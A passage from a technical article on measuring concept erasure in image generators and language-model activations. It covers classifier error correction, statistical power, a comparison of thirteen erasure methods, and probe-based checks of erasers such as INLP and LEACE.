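With a true-positive rate t of 0.75 and a false-positive rate f of 0.05, the observed rate rises linearly from 5% when no picture shows a donkey to 75% when every picture does. The lower end, f, is the false-positive floor. If the classifier still detects a concept in 5% of pictures after erasure, the erasure may be complete. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) raises this concern about NudeNet, a small classifier that many studies use to count nude images after an edit meant to prevent them, and adds a multimodal language model as another judge.

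The slope t − f is the attenuation factor. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that a true change of Δθ appears as a change of (t − f)Δθ. For example, if the share of real donkeys halves from 100% to 50%, the observed rate falls from 75% to 40%, so a loss of 50 percentage points is measured as a loss of 35.

Whether a single reading is too high or too low depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the errors cancel at a true rate of θ = f/(f + 1 − t), which is 1/6 in this example. The classifier undercounts donkeys when the true rate is above about 17% and overcounts them when it is below.

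Many studies divide the edited model's rate by the unedited model's. If f is zero, t cancels and the ratio is correct. For the objects that Gandikota and colleagues left alone, the 15-point drop from 78.2% is a 19% loss relative to the unedited model's rate. But the ratio doesn't remove the floor set by f. In the donkey example, a model that has lost donkeys completely still scores 5/75, or 7% retention.

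### Errors that stay constant and errors that change

If t and f stay the same before and after an edit, classifier error can make a true change look smaller. It can't produce a change when θ is unchanged, because p then also stays the same, apart from sampling noise. If t is also greater than f, classifier error can't reverse the direction of a change.

An edit that makes the pictures look strange can change t or f as well. Suppose every picture shows a donkey both before and after, but t falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The observed rate falls by 5 points although the model has lost no donkeys. Anyone who then corrected for attenuation would report a loss of 7 points. Writing 0 for before and 1 for after, the general formula is

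p₁ − p₀ = (t₀ − f₀)(θ₁ − θ₀) + (t₁ − t₀)θ₁ + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − θ₁).

Only the first term reflects a change in what the model draws. The other two can also hide damage, for example when the edited model's failed attempts at donkeys look enough like donkeys to raise f.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined whether an automatic scorer's error rate changed between prompts. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received follow-up prompts, some neutral and some applying pressure. The scorer judged whether each reply made an unsupported claim, and the study compared its judgments with those of another language model. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6%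 under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 20 to 38 negative replies per prompt, these differences weren't statistically significant.

Crayton's matched comparison is stronger evidence. It covered 300 combinations of model and question. Measured with the scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral prompt. Measured with the reference model, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). If the reference model was right, most of the apparent effect came from scorer error.

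### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ̂ = (p̂ − f̂)/(t̂ − f̂).

The hats mark estimates, and t̂ and f̂ come from a labelled calibration set. If t̂ = 0.75, f̂ = 0.05 and the classifier detects a donkey in 54% of the pictures, the corrected rate is 0.49/0.70, or 70%.

All three estimates contribute uncertainty. For n test pictures, and a calibration set with m₁ real positives and m₀ real negatives, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues use is

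[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)².

With 200 test pictures and 100 calibration pictures of each kind, the corrected 70% has a margin of error of ±13 points, compared with ±7 for the uncorrected 54%. The weights θ² and (1 − θ)² also indicate which kind of picture to label more of. If most pictures probably still show the concept, uncertainty about t matters far more than uncertainty about f, so the calibration set should consist mainly of real positives.

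In simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, Lee and colleagues found that a refined version of this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

The correction isn't always worthwhile. Labelling 200 random pictures by hand and counting the donkeys would give a margin of ±6 points at a true rate of 70%, about half that of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected classifier does better than using the same labels for a direct count, even if the classifier can label unlimited pictures. A classifier that is equally accurate on positives and negatives has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot replies met their condition, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

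### Where the correction fails

If t is close to f, the classifier hardly distinguishes real positives from negatives, and dividing by t − f magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average t − f of 0.41 for a language model judging which of two replies people preferred, but only 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. When t − f is 0.05, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

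Very wide intervals also appear in practice. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the correction to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements. For one model, EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate in open-ended answers was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. The interval includes the uncertainty in t and f, so it reflects how imprecise the estimate is.

When a concept is rare, false alarms can make up most of the detections, as they did for the horse probe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest, works through an example. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of what it flags does not break the rule. A successfully erased concept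 is also rare, so a reading taken after erasure depends mostly on f.

The observed rate can also fall below the estimated floor, which makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. It used a language model to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and estimated f at 3.2% from three errors in 94 calibration pairs. The Wilson interval for f runs from about 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent.

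When the classifier detects nothing, what we can conclude depends on how well we know t. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 conversations, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction can't recover these defects, since its numerator is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that detects nothing gives no information about the true rate. That holds for their system, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and didn't use the quality scores, so t was practically zero for most of these defects. But if t is known and high, finding nothing does limit the true rate. With no detections in 100 independent pictures, the upper 95% limit on the observed rate is about 3%. The true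 rate is then at most about 4% if t = 0.75, but could be as high as 15% if t = 0.20.

The correction also assumes that t and f in the calibration set hold for the pictures under test. They can stay the same when the concept becomes rarer, and Lee and colleagues showed that the estimate then remains unbiased while several alternatives do not. But an edited generator is a new model, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one calibration across models requires the judge to behave the same way on all of them. When Crayton estimated error rates separately for each prompt, another contrast fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference model's estimate was 7.0. The corrected interval was wide, from −14.6 to 19.7, because each prompt had only 48 calibration replies.

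Anyone who labels a fresh random sample of the edited model's pictures can use a simpler method, prediction-powered inference. It takes the classifier's rate on all the pictures and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones, without dividing by t − f. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. The labelled pictures must come from the same population as the rest, so each model needs its own labelled sample.

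### The smallest loss a test can detect

Attenuation matters most when the loss is small, because it shrinks the signal while the sampling noise stays. Suppose we generate 200 donkey pictures with the unedited model and 200 independent ones with the edited model. The classifier has t = 0.75 and f = 0.05, and every picture from the unedited model really shows a donkey, so the observed rate starts near 0.75. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

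√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the expected difference has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or about 12 points. Dividing by the attenuation factor of 0.70 gives a true loss of about 17 points. The edited model could lose one donkey in ten, and the test would usually miss it.

| Pictures from each model | Smallest true loss detected 80% of the time |
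|---|---|
| 50 | 35 points |
| 100 | 24 points |
| 200 | 17 points |
| 500 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points |
| 2,400 | 5 points |

These limits are slightly too low because they ignore the increase in variance as the observed rate falls toward 50%. Correcting for this raises the limit for 200 pictures from 17 points to 18. Classifier error accounts for most of the limit. With a perfect classifier, 200 pictures per model would be enough to detect a loss of about 4 points, because the unedited model would score 100% and even six failures would be statistically significant.

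Pairing pictures by seed can lower the smallest detectable loss without requiring more pictures. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise, and the seed fixes that noise. If both models get the same prompt and seed, they often produce similar pictures, and the classifier tends to make the same mistake on both. As with a probe tested on the same texts before and after an edit, the precision depends on how often the classifier's results differ within a pair. With independent pictures and no damage, the two results would differ 37.5% of the time. If pairing reduces this to 10%, the standard error falls from 4.3 points to 2.2, and the smallest detectable loss from 17 points to about 9.

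Pairing helps less with a heavy edit, which may produce a completely different picture from the same noise, but such an edit usually does enough damage to be obvious. Pairing also reduces only random error, so the attenuation factor is still 0.70, and a fall in t from 0.75 to 0.70 would still look like a loss.

### Thirteen ways to erase a horse

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) ran a large study of this kind of damage in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They argue that no method can reliably remove a concept from an image generator while leaving related concepts alone, because the concepts' activations overlap.

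They applied 13 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two calculate new weights directly, seven retrain the model, and four leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is drawing. The targets were dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, and each method erased one at a time. (Four of the methods also erased five more targets: snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car.) For each target they used four kinds of prompt:

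- Direct prompts name the target, such as "horse".
- Indirect prompts leave out the name but describe things that go with it, such as a jockey at a racetrack.
- Neighbour prompts name related concepts, such as donkey or mare.
- Control prompts name unrelated things, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

A typical run had 100 direct pictures, 100 to 235 indirect ones, and 50 for each of ten candidate neighbours and three controls. All models used the same seeds. CLIP then gave each picture the best-fitting of 65 labels.

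In-domain accuracy is the share of the 650 neighbour and control pictures that CLIP labelled as the concept in the prompt. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on each close neighbour divided by the unedited model's, averaged over those neighbours. Control preservation is the same measure for the controls. The table gives averages over the five main targets for five of the methods.

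| Method | Direct pictures without the target | Indirect pictures with the target | In-domain accuracy | Share of baseline | Neighbour preservation | Control preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 58.7% | 70.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 67.1% | 95% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% | 84% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 55.4% | 79% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
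| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 43.3% | 61% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 19.7% | 28% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

(STEREO's 98.5% is the average of its results for the five targets. The paper's summary table gives 99.8%.)

On average across targets, no method kept the target out of more than 90% of direct pictures while preserving more than 80% of neighbour accuracy. The only individual targets for which any method met both thresholds were castle and snake, which overlapped least with their neighbours.

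### Why 70% is the starting point

Here too the baseline is the unedited model's score, 70.45%, so UCE's 67.1% is a loss of about 3 points, not the 33 points that separate it from 100%. The baseline also varies with the target, from 53.8% for castle's set of concepts to 85.5% for cat's. When ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, erased castles, in-domain accuracy was 48.2%, less than 6 points below castle's baseline.

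Wang and colleagues report that CLIP had a true-positive rate of 97.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.55%, but they measured these rates only on the five targets, using 100 labelled pictures of each. The negatives for "dog" were the 400 pictures of cats, bears, horses and castles. In the retention test, CLIP had to tell a labrador from a retriever, a mare from a stallion, and a fortress from a citadel, a stronghold or a keep. It could be much less accurate at these finer distinctions, which might explain the 70% baseline.

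If the target error rates held for the neighbours and controls, the correction would give (0.7045 − 0.0055)/(0.970 − 0.0055), or 72%, meaning the unedited model fails to draw the requested concept more than a quarter of the time. If instead the model always drew the requested concept, CLIP's true-positive rate on these concepts would be only about 70%. The model's actual success rate is probably between 72% and 100%, since a model prompted for a mule might well draw a horse, and CLIP might well label a mare as a horse. Hand-labelling a few hundred neighbour pictures would narrow that range.

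The error rates affect the results even for the targets. CLIP recognised 90% of the labelled dogs, so it should classify about 10% of the unedited model's dog pictures as "without the target". The paper lists 0%, which is probably a convention rather than a measurement. For the five extra targets, it lists 2.6% to 9.2%.

Dividing by the baseline removes much of this problem but makes the results noisy where the baseline is low. If CLIP recognises only 15 of 50 pictures of a neighbour before the edit, the standard error of that neighbour's ratio is about 30 percentage points, assuming the pictures made before and after the edit are independent. Using the same seeds for both sets reduces this error by an unknown amount, and averaging over five to eight neighbours reduces it further.

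Some of the retention figures are also hard to reconcile. After SalUn, another retraining method, erased butterflies, in-domain accuracy fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, yet neighbour preservation was 73.1% and control preservation was 93.9%. In-domain accuracy pools those neighbours and controls with a few more distant candidates, so it should have stayed far above 0.9%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they were measured on different images.

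### The overlap bound

Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off by the overlap between concepts' activation regions. A concept's activation region is the set of activations, at one layer and one step of image generation, for prompts whose pictures contain the concept. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's slightly enlarged region that other concepts' regions also cover. They estimate it from 50 prompts per concept, as the fraction of the target's activations that lie close to an activation of a neighbouring concept. The estimates are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

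Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit. Their theorem states that the average movement of activations for non-target prompts is at least

κ(1 − ε)/L.

The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that moving an activation by a distance d changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most L·d. A prompt that always produced a horse now does so with probability ε at most, so its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
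2. Assume that every activation in the enlarged target region moves at least that far, including those of non-target prompts.
3. Assume that at least a share κ of non-target prompts have activations in the overlap. The average movement is then at least κ times the minimum.

With their estimate of L = 0.174 and ε = 0.05, the minimum in the first step is about 5.5. The bound is then about 4.9 for dog and 1.5 for castle.

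The third assumption is doubtful because κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts, not the share of non-target prompts that fall in the overlap. Suppose the prompts cover 100 other concepts equally often, and only "mare" overlaps with "horse". In the paper's data, mare alone covers 78% of the horse activations, so κ would be 0.78. But only 1% of the non-target prompts name a mare, so at most 1% can fall in the overlap. The bound would be more plausible if it applied only to close neighbours. The second assumption is also strong, since the definition of erasure doesn't require a donkey prompt to change just because its activation lies near a horse's.

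Even if the bound holds, it only sets a minimum for how far the activations move, not for how many donkeys the model must lose. L caps how much a given movement can change the picture, but doesn't guarantee that the picture changes at all. In the experiments, erasing "dog" with ESD moved the neighbours' activations by 235 on average, and neighbour preservation was 93.5%. With STEREO they moved by 257, and preservation was 1.8%. ESD also erased less, with dogs still in 25% of direct pictures, but the movement alone hardly distinguishes the two edits.

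### Could the classifier have produced the trade-off?

Wang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not a measurement artefact, because neighbour preservation differs by more than 70 points between methods and noise would not produce such a consistent gap. A gap that large does rule out sampling noise, since with 250 neighbour pictures per target and an observed rate near 70%, the standard error of a difference is about 4 points even without pairing.

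They also argue that classifier error can't differ across methods, because all the methods share the same classifier, labels and prompts. This doesn't follow, because the true-positive rate also depends on the pictures, which each method changes in its own way.

STEREO reduced in-domain accuracy to 28% of its baseline. If the model had kept all its concepts and false positives were negligible, CLIP's true-positive rate would have had to fall by the same proportion, for example from 0.75 to 0.21, which means missing almost four in five correct pictures. That is hard to believe, particularly as the paper's sample pictures show visibly ruined donkeys. For UCE, a fall from 0.75 to 0.71 would account for the entire loss of in-domain accuracy. Classifier error therefore can't account for the severe damage at one end of the trade-off, but the measurements don't establish that the mildest methods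 did any damage to in-domain accuracy.

The claim that damage grows with overlap is more vulnerable to classifier error. For STEREO, neighbour preservation falls in the predicted order, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. But ESD does best on dog, the target with the most overlap. The four-method averages for the five extra targets also follow the predicted order, though they range only from 65.0% to 58.8%, and those for fish, tree and butterfly are within a percentage point of each other.

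The false-positive floor could produce some of that trend. If the unedited model always drew the right concept and the edit truly preserved a share r of the neighbours, the ratio of observed rates would be r + (1 − r)f/p₀, where p₀ is the baseline rate. The same false-positive rate f therefore inflates measured preservation more when the baseline is low. Snake, with the least overlap of the five, had a baseline in-domain accuracy of 31.1%, and car, with the most, had 87.5%. With r = 0.6 and f = 0.05, snake's score would rise by about 6 points and car's by about 2, and this difference of about 4 points is most of the gap between their scores. But the floor can't account for STEREO's 30-point difference between castle and dog unless f was much higher for castle's neighbours.

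Activation movement provides a check that doesn't involve CLIP. For all five retraining methods that Wang and colleagues measured, the neighbours' activations moved more, on average, when the target had more overlap, though for SalUn the rank correlation was only 0.10. This supports the idea that edits spread through shared activations, but ESD's result on dog shows how weakly movement predicts lost concepts. (Probes on the edited activations can test more directly whether a concept is still there.)

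Other experiments make it likely that damage to related concepts is real. On FLUX, a newer image generator, ESD cut neighbour preservation to between 36% and 41% while the controls stayed above 95%, although CLIP again classified the images. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) used several metrics and found that most erasure techniques had trouble with visually similar and semantically related concepts. One could measure how much of the trend with overlap comes from CLIP's errors by hand-labelling neighbour pictures from the unedited and edited models for dog and castle, and rescoring the rest with broader labels. With broader labels, a retriever in place of a labrador would still count as a dog.

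## Using probes to check what an edit removed from the activations

An output classifier can show that a model has stopped drawing horses, but not whether its activations still encode the concept. A probe can test this. The test is clearest for edits that erase a concept by changing the activations directly, because there are exact conditions for what a linear probe can still recover after such an edit.

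### Removing one direction at a time

The simplest eraser deletes the part of each activation that a probe relies on. For a probe with weights w, it replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

With w = (2, −1) and h = (3, 1), both w·h and w·w equal 5, so h′ = h − w = (1, 2) and w·h′ = 0. The edit makes this product 0 for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score.

Usually other directions carry the concept too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the step, a method they named iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

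1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project out its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

One test used word vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds of editing, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

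The earlier two-coordinate example, where the class means differ by (1, 3), shows why one round of projection isn't enough. Projecting out the best probe's direction, w = (1, 1/3), leaves a mean difference of (−0.8, 2.4), and a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.73, down from 0.84. A second round removes the remaining difference, but it also removes all other information because it moves every activation to the same point.

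### Erasing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. It introduces least-squares concept erasure, which makes the means equal with the smallest possible edit.

With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises, a linear probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. If the class means are equal, the average scores are too, so a constant guess at that score does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, we can start from the best constant guess, where the probe's weight vector w is zero, and move w slightly toward μ₁ − μ₀. This lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

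The closed form is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the overall mean and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes this simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the overall covariance matrix. Here w is the Fisher direction, up to scale. LEACE therefore uses the Fisher discriminant to decide how far to move each activation, and moves it along the difference of class means. In the two-coordinate example with classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 7.5, compared with 10.7 for deleting the component along Δμ. Both edits make the class means equal in one step.

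The difference between the number of dimensions INLP and LEACE remove is much larger with many classes. *LEACE* compares the two methods at erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT, a language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

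If two classes have the same mean, linear probes can't separate them, but nonlinear probes may still be able to. In the earlier example of a red clump inside a blue ring, the classes already have the same mean, so LEACE would change nothing. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of INLP, a network with one hidden layer could still tell male-biased from female-biased words with 85.0% accuracy.

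Even for linear classifiers, the theorem covers convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for 90% of positive examples and −9 for the other 10%, with the signs reversed for negative examples. The coordinate averages zero in both classes, so logistic regression would give it zero weight, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of examples correctly.

The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, gender might be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn a trace that linear probes miss back into one the probes can detect. To prevent this, *LEACE* describes erasing the concept at each layer in order, fitting each eraser on activations changed by the earlier erasures.

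### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights it had before the edit, while a retrained probe is trained from scratch on the edited activations. If a frozen probe has weights w and the edit projects out w, the probe must fail, no matter how much information remains. A frozen probe can also fail when an edit removes no information. For example, if an edit rotated all the activations, a frozen probe could fall to chance, while a retrained one would recover the original accuracy by learning weights rotated to match.

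| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The concept is still there, in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | The activations moved, but the information remains |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe can no longer recover the concept |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too little data or a poor fit |

Frozen probes are still useful because the rest of the network is frozen too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either, so a retrained probe can't show which edit would disturb the later layers more. A frozen classifier's predictions usually differ between the two edits.

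*LEACE* reports that the accuracy of a classifier predicting people's professions from BERT activations fell from 79.3% to 77.3% when gender was erased. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, so a little under half of the loss came from activations moving relative to the original classifier.

### Why the eraser and the new probe need separate data

An eraser makes the class means exactly equal on the examples used to fit the eraser. By the theorem, a logistic probe retrained on those examples will not detect the class, even if the eraser barely works on new examples.

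The earlier calculation, with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and class means three standard deviations apart, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose we estimate the mean difference from 1,000 examples and project it out. Because of estimation error, this removes only about 35% of the squared distance between the true means, leaving them 2.4 standard deviations apart. The best possible probe would have an AUROC of 0.96 after the edit, compared with 0.98 before. A probe retrained on the same 1,000 examples used for the edit would have an AUROC of 0.5, while one trained on a different 1,000 would reach about 0.81. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the gap is usually smaller.

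The data should have three parts: one to fit the eraser, one to train the new probe and one to test it. Related examples should stay in the same part. Training a nonlinear probe on the edited activations also helps, because a linear eraser is designed to remove only the information a linear probe can detect.

### Probes for other concepts

Measuring off-target damage requires probes for concepts that the edit should have left alone. Researchers score these probes on the same held-out examples before and after the edit, and compare the change with the noise floor. Classifier errors make small losses look smaller here too. In the probes' training data, the concept being probed should be independent of the erased one. Otherwise, a profession probe may rely partly on gender and lose accuracy when gender is erased, even if the information about profession is intact.

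Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used this approach to compare six ways of editing BERT's activations. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". The edits targeted whether the subject was singular or plural, and were meant to preserve the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". They used 40% of the sentences to fit the edits, another 40% to train probes to check them, and 20% for testing. The probes were trained on data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent, and identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

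Completeness measures how close the subject probe's probabilities came to the edit's goal. The goal was 50–50 for a removal and full confidence in the opposite grammatical number for a reversal. Preservation (which Canby and colleagues call selectivity) measures how little the other probe's probabilities changed. A perfect score on either measure is 1. The table gives each method's final-layer scores at its best setting.

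| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Reverses, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

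No method did well on both measures at every layer. The nonlinear methods had the highest harmonic means in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

The low scores for removal are hard to interpret because the checking probes were frozen. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the probe's probabilities were still around 83% to 17% on average, but the measure doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer was right. If an edit removed all information about the subject's number and the probe still gave confident, arbitrary answers, the score would be just as low. Canby and colleagues raise a related concern, that the probes had never trained on anything like an activation with number removed, because no English sentence has a subject with no number. Retraining the probes on edited activations would show how much information was left.

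Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested steering, which pushes activations toward a concept instead of erasing it. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They used sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These networks rewrite an activation as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Most features predicted only one concept, so one might expect steering with a feature to affect only that concept.

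In one experiment, researchers set the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its highest training value, then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. Their score divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across 12 combinations of model, autoencoder and training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so the average side effect is about half as large as the intended one.

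The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can therefore each change several concepts without interfering with each other. Some of the measured side effects may come from the probes, which were trained only on unsteered activations and had to extrapolate to extreme ones. Repeating the measurement at lower steering strengths would help check this.

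### How a probe can guide an eraser to the wrong features

When an eraser uses a probe, the probe's mistakes cause errors in what it erases. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

In this example, the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents profession. Two people in the positive gender class are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two in the negative class are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the classes with a margin of 1. Tilting the probe to w = (1, 1) widens the margin to 1.41, because the gender and profession coordinates have the same sign for the two people closest to the boundary. A method that maximises the margin therefore produces the tilted probe, and logistic regression tends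 toward the same answer on separable data.

INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which moves someone at (3, 1) to (1, −1) and reverses the sign of their profession coordinate. Later rounds can't undo this mixing. Each further projection generally shrinks the activations, and Kumar and colleagues show that enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

One test of concept erasure used classifiers trained on data where the concept never varied, so they had no reason to use it and erasing it should have done no harm. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced this classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between the concept and the task label. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation. Stopping the erasure early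 wasn't safe either. In a synthetic task where the concept matched the label in 80% of examples, the classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy began to drop than it had before any erasure.

These classifiers were frozen, so the edit may have lowered their accuracy partly by moving the activations rather than by removing information. A frozen classifier is still the right test if the edited activations will go back into an unchanged model.

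Later methods address parts of this argument. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces the repeated probes with a single projection along the difference of class means. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. LEACE also takes one step, so it avoids the gradual collapse. In the four-person example, gender and profession are uncorrelated, so the class means differ only in the gender coordinate and LEACE leaves every profession coordinate unchanged. If they were correlated, the class means would also differ in profession, and LEACE would change that too.

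Holstege and colleagues address this case by adding a constraint that keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. The method therefore requires that label. The constraint can help a frozen linear classifier, but they prove that it makes no difference to one retrained without regularisation.

Nonlinear erasers can also damage other concepts. *Shielded Representations* (2023) edits activations along the gradient of a nonlinear probe, which avoids removing dimensions as INLP does. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, also use a nonlinear probe and retrain it every eight rounds, because new probes can find traces that the old one missed. They move each activation only a short distance at a time, and only in directions along which nearby unedited activations vary. Across 119 text and image settings, adding this method to earlier erasers consistently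 reduced what new probes could recover, with little harm to the control concepts. The constraint on movement limits the damage Kumar and colleagues describe but doesn't remove its cause, since the probe can still pick up correlated features.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an eraser without using a probe. An encoder produces an erased version of the activation, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the original from that version and the concept's label. Training also penalizes statistical dependence between the erased version and the concept. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from the erased version, and all other information is preserved. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, and the proof assumes that the other information is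 already independent of the concept. When gender and profession are correlated, profession helps predict gender, so no eraser can hide gender completely and keep profession intact.

### Random directions are an easy comparison

Deleting any direction does some damage, so researchers often compare the effect of deleting a concept direction with that of deleting a random one. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. By symmetry, each averages 1/d, so a typical cosine has a size of about 1/√d. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and its concept direction in Qwen3-4B. This matches the expected size, since the model's activations have 2,560 dimensions and 1/√2,560 is about 0.02.

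A random direction is almost certain to miss the concept. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tested 17 concepts on 29 models. Deleting the concept direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, while deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every case, deleting the concept direction reduced separation more than deleting any of the ten random directions. The ratio between the two averages is over 900, but Henry warns against treating it as an effect size, because doubling the number of dimensions would roughly double the ratio even if the concept were no easier to erase.

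A larger effect than deleting a random direction also doesn't show that an edit is precise. *LEACE* compares its method with SAL, an older eraser that makes the class means equal without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Both erasers had a far larger effect than the random control, but much of SAL's effect was probably damage to other features.

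### Controls that are harder to beat

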